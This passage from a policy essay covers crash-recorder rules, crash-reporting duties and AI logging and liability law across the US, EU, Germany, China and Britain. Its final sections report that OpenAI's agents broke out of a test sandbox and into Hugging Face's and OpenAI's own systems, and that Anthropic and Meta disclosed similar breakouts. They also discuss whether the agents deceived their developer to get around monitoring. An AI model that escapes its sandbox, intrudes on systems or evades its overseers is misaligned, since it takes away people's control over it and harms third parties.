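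Carmakers said they needed more memory and bigger power reserves so that the recorder could finish saving 20 seconds of data if the crash cut the electricity. NHTSA estimated that this would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, so the expense is a weak reason for delay. Design schedules are a better reason, since suppliers said they finish software 18 months before production begins. The industry also had leverage, warning that some manufacturers might switch their recorders off, which Part 563 allows.

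### What the recorder leaves out

Part 563's definition of recorder data excludes audio and video. The rule also doesn't require a record of what the car's software detected, what path it planned, or whether a driver-assistance system was on. The NTSB has repeatedly asked for the last of these.

In the Key Largo crash, even the longer record would have shown only McGee's driving: his speed, his foot on the accelerator and any braking. The evidence of what the car had detected was in the Autopilot snapshot, which no recorder rule covered.

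A group within the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to require a second kind of recorder, for automated driving. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond its proposal and because Congress had asked only about the length of the recording. The agency treats the two recorders as separate systems. An event data recorder shows how the car moved, while a recorder for automated driving shows whether a person or the software was in control.

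### Recorders for automated driving

A UN working group says this second recorder is meant to help establish "the cause of any crash" and the status of the driving system and the driver (Doherty, 2021, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*). UN Regulation 157 was the first international rule to require one. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver having to watch the road, though the driver must take over when asked.

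Unlike a flight recorder, which records continuously, the Regulation 157 recorder makes an entry only when the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a serious fault. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to a second and, where relevant, a reason. It must also be possible to tell which software version was running, which investigators would need to know for a replay. But if the software fails to brake for a pedestrian, investigators can't tell why from these entries.

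Regulation 157 leaves rules on data access to national law. OICA, the carmakers' international association, complained about the lack of common rules on access and retrieval in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022). It also noted that some countries wanted extra data, such as location.

Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car with an automated driving system to store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a fault occurs. If someone needs these data for a legal claim over a crash, the car's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the car, must arrange for that person to get them. An injured pedestrian can therefore obtain the data without owning the car.

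German law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. That can be before the victim's time to sue runs out. The usual time limit for claims is also three years, but it runs from the end of the year in which the injured person learned of the claim. After a crash in January 2026, the data could be deleted in January 2029, while the victim could sue until the end of that year.

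For driverless vehicles, section 1g of the same Act requires the keeper to store much more, including speed, acceleration, weather conditions, the state of the software and external commands sent to the vehicle. The keeper must give the data to the federal motor transport authority on request, and crash victims can request the data they need for a claim. If a robotaxi company keeps its own fleet, as Cruise did, victims still have to ask the company whose car hit them, but the company has a duty to answer.

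China's mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect for new vehicle types on 1 January 2026. It covers cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time. Besides dated entries like those in Regulation 157, it requires data on the vehicle's movement, the driving system, the driver's actions and the surroundings for a period around a crash. This is closer to what investigators needed in Key Largo. However, it is a technical standard for the device and doesn't give victims a right to the data. Local rules add retention periods. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation requires at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident, including video from inside and outside the car, and at least 30 days' storage. Once police there have verified the records, they can use them to decide who was at fault.

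Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details of recording and sharing data to regulations. In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, proposed that the company responsible for a self-driving car keep its data for 39 months and give insurers what they need to settle claims. The usual time limit for an injury claim in Britain is three years, so the data would be kept for three months beyond it, which would avoid the German problem. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold safety information, with heavier penalties in some cases of death or serious injury.

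| Rule | Main contents | How long the data last | Who can get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | Locked after an airbag deployment; later events may overwrite other records | The owner or lessee, and others under listed exceptions |
| UN Regulation 157 | Dated entries on who was in control, and faults | Oldest entries go first; a footnote suggests room for 2,500, or about six months | Left to national law |
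| China's GB 44497-2024 | Dated entries, plus vehicle, driver and surroundings around a crash | Sets requirements for the device, not a period for keeping copies | Left to other laws |
| Germany's section 63a | Time and position at changes of control, takeover requests and faults | Six months, or three years after a crash | Traffic authorities, and people with a crash claim |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Left to regulations | 39 months proposed | Insurers, under the same proposal |

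On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a recorder that makes safety data "available for oversight". During the drafting, the working group on recorders agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. That would fill one of the biggest gaps in Regulation 157, though negotiators revised the recording requirements again in June.

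These rules may eventually apply to American cars. S&P Global lists the United States among the countries that supported them. NHTSA had written in May that a US vote for a global regulation on such recorders would oblige it to begin rulemaking to consider the requirement, which it could still reject.

Even then, the rule would not cover Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, because they count as driver assistance. The UN and Chinese recorders described here are for systems that take over the driving.

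### Who owns the recorder's data

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Anyone else needs to fit one of the exceptions:

- a court or another authority with jurisdiction permits it;
- the owner or lessee consents, which can include agreeing to a subscription service that explains how it will use the data;
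- the NTSB or NHTSA needs the data for an investigation;
- emergency services need them to respond to a crash;
- researchers use them for traffic safety without revealing whose car it was.

The recorder's data belong to the car's owner, which protects drivers from an insurer or carmaker that wants to read the data without asking. This rule doesn't help a pedestrian, who doesn't own the car and would have to go to court for the data. The driver may also lose this protection once an insurer writes off the car and takes ownership of the wreck.

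The Act doesn't cover most of what a modern car sends its manufacturer. It covers only data that the recorder retains, and it uses Part 563's definition of a recorder, which excludes video. McGee owned his Tesla and so owned its recorder data, but the Act gave him no claim to the Autopilot snapshot on Tesla's servers. Owning the data in a device also doesn't oblige a company to hand over a copy it holds elsewhere. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further by letting the user of a connected product request data that the manufacturer can readily obtain, but a pedestrian still doesn't have this right because they aren't the user.

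### When a carmaker must report a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued in April 2025, took effect that June and runs for three years from the date of issue. It covers a crash if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. An attempt to turn the system on also counts, even if the system did not engage.

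| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit, or an airbag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Other crashes with over $1,000 of damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Crashes with less damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the car crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object |

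The one-day deadline that applied to Cruise is gone. The five days start when the company receives notice from any source, such as a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the claim. If a company learns something materially new about a crash it reported under the five-day deadline, it must update the report by the middle of the next month.

Under the 30-second window, a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that its system switched off just before impact, as Autopilot did in Key Largo. But the order depends on the company finding out about the crash, which took Ford nearly two weeks in San Antonio. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, criticised the order's 2025 version for no longer requiring some reports and doing little about underreporting.

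Companies can also report late. In September 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla had attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Fines for violating the order can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

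Companies report a crash by filling in a form rather than submitting logs. They state what data exist but can complete the form without attaching any video. NHTSA can then request more, as it did in March 2026 when it asked Tesla for data on eight reported crashes.

### Tesla's blacked-out reports

NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Under the order, companies must keep these claims narrow and mark the specific words in the narrative that they want to withhold.

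Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash reports, and the other two fields it can redact in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. NHTSA still gets Tesla's full text, whereas Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of the report itself.

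Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers its answers on the eight crashes, not the narratives. It says publishing the answers would reveal what Tesla's software can do, what data its cars capture and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, The Washington Post sued NHTSA to get the hidden fields, and Tesla argued in that case that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software works.

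The argument about versions has some merit, but a competitor wouldn't learn much from crash counts alone. If one version had 40 crashes and another had ten, the first might have driven four times as far, so the competitor would also need the mileage for each version. The case for hiding whole narratives is even weaker, because Tesla could black out technical details and leave the description of the crash.

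Tesla nevertheless won most of the dispute. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington found the narratives and the version data exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, because releasing them would harm Tesla competitively. But the judge found that NHTSA hadn't shown that releasing the operating-conditions field would cause harm. That field may be the most useful of the three to crash victims, since the Key Largo plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. In September, five months after the ruling was reported, Lambert still described the field as hidden.

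The ruling lets NHTSA withhold the narratives but doesn't stop Tesla from publishing them. By May 2026, Tesla had refiled all 17 of its robotaxi crash reports with the narratives public, according to Electrek. The narratives showed that remote human operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, which readers of the redacted reports could have blamed on the software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in one of these crashes, the operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence.

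Later narratives are similarly plain. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, which says that a robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and that one rider reported seeking medical care. These details seem unlikely to help a competitor.

Tesla hasn't done the same for its driver-assistance reports, which cover far more crashes. Lambert has been identifying some of the fatal ones by matching the time, city, vehicle and other visible details to local news stories. This can show that Tesla reported driver assistance in a particular crash, but not what the system did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in which a Tesla was stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped.

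## Logging, retention and disclosure duties in AI law

Recorder rules cover only vehicles. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require logs from AI systems in other fields, including hiring, lending and medicine, but not before December 2027. A second EU law, on defective products, lets courts order companies to hand over evidence. California already requires AI developers to report some incidents, though apparently not ones like the Hugging Face break-in.

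### Which systems the EU's logging rules cover

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit or assessing asylum claims. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under a safety law listed in Annex I and that an outside body has to assess before sale.

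Most of the systems in the earlier cases are neither.

| System | Do the logging rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Surgical navigation with AI, like TruDi | Probably, for new models sold in the EU from August 2028 |
| Cruise's taxis and Tesla's Autopilot | No, because the EU regulates vehicles separately |
| ChatGPT in ordinary use | No, because general conversation isn't a listed use |
| OpenAI's agents during in-house tests | No, because the Act exempts most testing before a product goes on the market |

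A company that turned ChatGPT into a tool for ranking job applicants would have to comply with the rules, but the rules would still not have covered Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT.

Industrial machinery is now a partial exception too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, removes machinery from the Act's main rules and requires the European Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. The list of rules to copy includes the developer's duty to keep logs but not the deployer's. If a robot's logs stay at the factory using it and the Commission copies only the listed rules, nobody may have to keep them.

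### From the log to the regulator

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its use, but for most systems the Act doesn't specify what the log must contain. A hiring tool might comply by recording the time, the software version and each applicant's score, without storing the prompt or any reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues think investigators need far more than this.

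The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match and the people who checked the result. These logs are good evidence if the system picks out the wrong person, but if it fails to identify someone it should have, there may be no image to examine, because the rule covers only images that matched.

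Under Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the developer and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. If a bank runs a credit-scoring system on the developer's servers, the developer may be the only one with logs. The developer's instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. This should help hospitals, which often can't read their own machines' logs.

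A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the developer immediately and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the developer must report the incident as soon as it finds that its system probably contributed, and no later than a fixed deadline.

| Serious incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
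| Death | 10 days |
| Serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Medical devices are different. Injuries go through the existing medical device reports, and Article 73 adds only breaches of fundamental rights.

The developer then investigates its own system. As under the EU's medical device rules, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. But this restriction applies to alterations made during an investigation and doesn't expressly cover routine deletion. A developer could report an incident on day 15 and let the log be deleted on schedule in month six. That would be hard to reconcile with its duty to cooperate with the authorities, but an explicit order to keep the log would leave less room for dispute.

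Article 74 gives the national authorities that enforce product rules full access to the developer's documentation and training data, where they need it. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found testing and documents insufficient. Article 21 lets them request the logs. These powers go well beyond what METR had at OpenAI. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that no standard procedure exists for developers to disclose evidence to outside investigators, so an authority could still receive a log or a training set it has no tools to read.

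Articles 21 and 74 give no rights to the person who was harmed. For most Annex III uses, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it, but this right does not extend to the system's logs.

### The postponed dates

The logging and retention rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That is a fair reason to delay the logging rules, because Article 12 is so general that companies need the standards to know what to record.

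The rules on incident reports and authorities' access have formally applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. But the amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so there is probably nothing to report under Article 73 yet.

The European Union's logging rules do not apply to high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same model, including those sold later. A developer that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the logging rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were on the market before the new dates.

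Software changes often, so the exemption should end sooner for AI than for products such as lifts. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether an update is significant. Anyone who wants to dispute that judgment needs a record of what the update changed, which the developer also holds.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people their own way to obtain evidence. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, so it covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. Each member state must write it into national law.

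Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, people can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They can't claim for discrimination or purely financial losses alone. The directive therefore does little for a job applicant rejected by a biased system, even though hiring tools are among the systems that will have to keep logs under the AI Act. The two laws overlap mainly in products such as medical devices.

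A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove negligence. To get evidence from the company under Article 9, they must first bring a claim in court and present enough facts and evidence to make it plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate, but must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. Such an order would have helped the Key Largo plaintiffs, who needed a hacker to read Tesla's format.

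If the company fails to disclose, Article 10 requires an EU court to presume that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the claimant must still prove the damage. The court presumes that the defect caused the damage only if the damage is typical of that defect. The claimant doesn't have to show why the company failed to disclose. In a US federal court, by contrast, a party that loses electronic records faces an adverse inference only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

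The directive doesn't define "plausible", so national courts will probably set different thresholds at first. Parents who have found months of conversations on their child's phone could meet almost any of them. A shooting victim who has never seen the shooter's chats would find this much harder, though disclosure matters most in such cases.

Under the directive, claimants must support their claim with evidence before they can obtain disclosure, and they can get only what is necessary. A US plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can ask for years of internal messages. Trade associations therefore appear to have exaggerated when they objected during the negotiations that the directive would bring American-style discovery to Europe and encourage speculative claims aimed at companies' secrets.

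Industry has a stronger complaint about the burden of proof. Even after full disclosure, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Companies say this effectively reverses the burden for any complex product. A developer could hand over every trace it has and still face the presumption because nobody can explain why the model did what it did. But someone has to bear the risk of that uncertainty, and the developer chose to sell a product whose behaviour it can't explain. The requirement to show that a defect is likely also protects companies against weak claims.

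### A harm discovered in month eight

Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The AI Act's minimum retention period is six months and starts much earlier.

Suppose software in a hospital misses a tumour on a scan taken on 1 March 2029. The hospital and the developer keep the logs for six months. The patient learns of the mistake in month eight.

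| Date | Months after the scan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | 0 | The software misses the tumour |
| 1 September 2029 | 6 | The minimum retention period ends, and both delete their logs |
| 1 November 2029 | 8 | The patient learns of the mistake and the three years begin |
| 1 November 2032 | 44 | Last day to sue |

The logs have already been gone for two months when the patient is diagnosed, so even a lawsuit filed that day would come too late to preserve them. By the last day to sue, they have been gone for 38 months.

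The presumption of defect probably wouldn't help a claimant if the company had lawfully deleted its log in month six, because the directive's disclosure duty covers only evidence the company has. With nothing to disclose, the company wouldn't have breached that duty, and it may be better off than a competitor that kept the log and refused to produce it. The directive's preamble does treat a product's inability to log its operation, where the law requires logging, as grounds for presuming a defect. A developer could therefore face the presumption if its system never made a log, but not if the system made one that was deleted on schedule.

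The patient can also rely on the rule for technically complex cases if there is enough other evidence to make a defect likely. Another argument is that six months was too short, because the AI Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose and missed tumours are often discovered later. I think that argument is right for cancer screening, but the patient would have to win it after the log was gone.

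Developers also have a reason to keep logs longer than the law requires, because a log showing that the system worked properly would be a good defence. But whether a company expects its logs to help or hurt it in court is a poor basis for deciding how long to keep them.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk AI, including at the request of people who hadn't sued yet. The Commission abandoned it in 2025. The directive wouldn't have saved this patient's log, because the patient didn't know about the mistake and so couldn't have asked a court to protect the evidence.

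To cover the whole period, logs would have to be kept for 36 months plus the time the harm takes to surface, or 44 months in this case. Even the 39 months proposed for self-driving cars in Britain would fall short. Keeping every log that long would raise the same privacy objection that OpenAI made to keeping deleted chats. Medical software has an easier solution, because hospitals already keep patients' scans for years. If they also stored the software's output, version and settings with each scan, and the developer kept the old versions, investigators could rerun the software on the scan long after the rest of the log had been deleted.

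### The order to keep Grok's records

A regulator can also stop deletion before anyone sues. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more.

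On 8 January 2026 the European Commission announced that it had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission doubted X's compliance and needed to be able to get the documents if it asked for them. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that he also said the Commission hadn't opened a new formal investigation. The Commission opened one 18 days later.

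The order's legal basis is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The order matches the power in Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, which lets the Commission make a very large platform keep all documents the Commission considers necessary for checking compliance. The Commission doesn't have to show that the company broke the law or that anyone plans to sue.

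The Commission described the order as an extension of one from January 2025. According to EUbusiness, the earlier order covered documents about changes to X's recommender algorithms, which choose the posts users see, and ran until 31 December 2025. It probably didn't cover much of Grok's image editing. The extension came before the formal investigation of Grok but after the images had begun to spread, and it couldn't restore anything X had already deleted.

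Very large platforms have to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. Anyone who wants to know whether staff foresaw the problem will therefore have to look at X's internal messages, test results and design documents. The order requires X to keep these records, but it allows only the Commission, and not the people in the photographs, to request them.

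The order may also be too short. Unless the European Commission extends it, it will expire on 31 December with the investigation unfinished. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no findings on Grok, and in December Vergnolle still described the investigation as pending. The Commission's previous case against X took almost two years to reach a fine. X would be unwise to delete the records when the order expires, but an extension would remove the doubt.

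Since July 2026 the EU has had a similar power under the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can order companies to retain all data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance. The power covers systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. It doesn't cover medical devices, cars or AI for critical infrastructure. It isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the AI Office can use it now, for example to enforce the ban on AI "nudification" that began to apply on 2 December.

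The AI Office can fine a company that ignores a retention order. Its inspectors can also copy records and seal rooms, but only on premises in the EU, and American developers keep much of their evidence elsewhere. The Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so it can't pass a file to an injured person's lawyer. A retention order could still help that lawyer indirectly, because the company must keep the records while the order lasts, and a court can order it to disclose them.

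### California's law and the Hugging Face break-in

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make misleading statements about their compliance, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework within weeks of the law taking effect. Outsiders can compare a company's published promises with its reports, but they need internal records to see what it did.

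Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report has to include little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The report isn't made public, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to it.

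OpenAI apparently didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason is persuasive because nobody was hurt, and SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

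The second is more doubtful. One category of incident in SB 53 requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. California could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but it would still have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. The best evidence for either would be in the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI holds. So in practice the developer decides whether an incident qualifies, using evidence the state hasn't seen.

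Outsiders therefore have no reliable count of such incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and none of them triggered SB 53, California's AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

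### New York's law, and whether anyone must keep the traces

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
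| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duty to keep model traces | None | None |

Neither law requires a developer to keep the model traces of an incident, even one it has to report. Under SB 53's main retention rule, a developer that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer could therefore delete the transcripts that would show whether it followed its safety framework, but still have to keep the framework's full text for years.

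The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after they stopped offering the model. It also defined incidents more broadly, including some in which a model acted on its own without causing injury. That definition might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but records detailed enough to repeat a test need not include a transcript of what the agents did. The amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of this text with language based on California's.

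In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the company wants the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. This would close part of the gap, since a developer can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took days to notice this one.

California's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow. According to The Next Web, it covers conduct that could bypass "a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, which the definition wouldn't cover. Monitoring also produces records, and California would need to add rules on how long developers must keep them and who can demand to see them.
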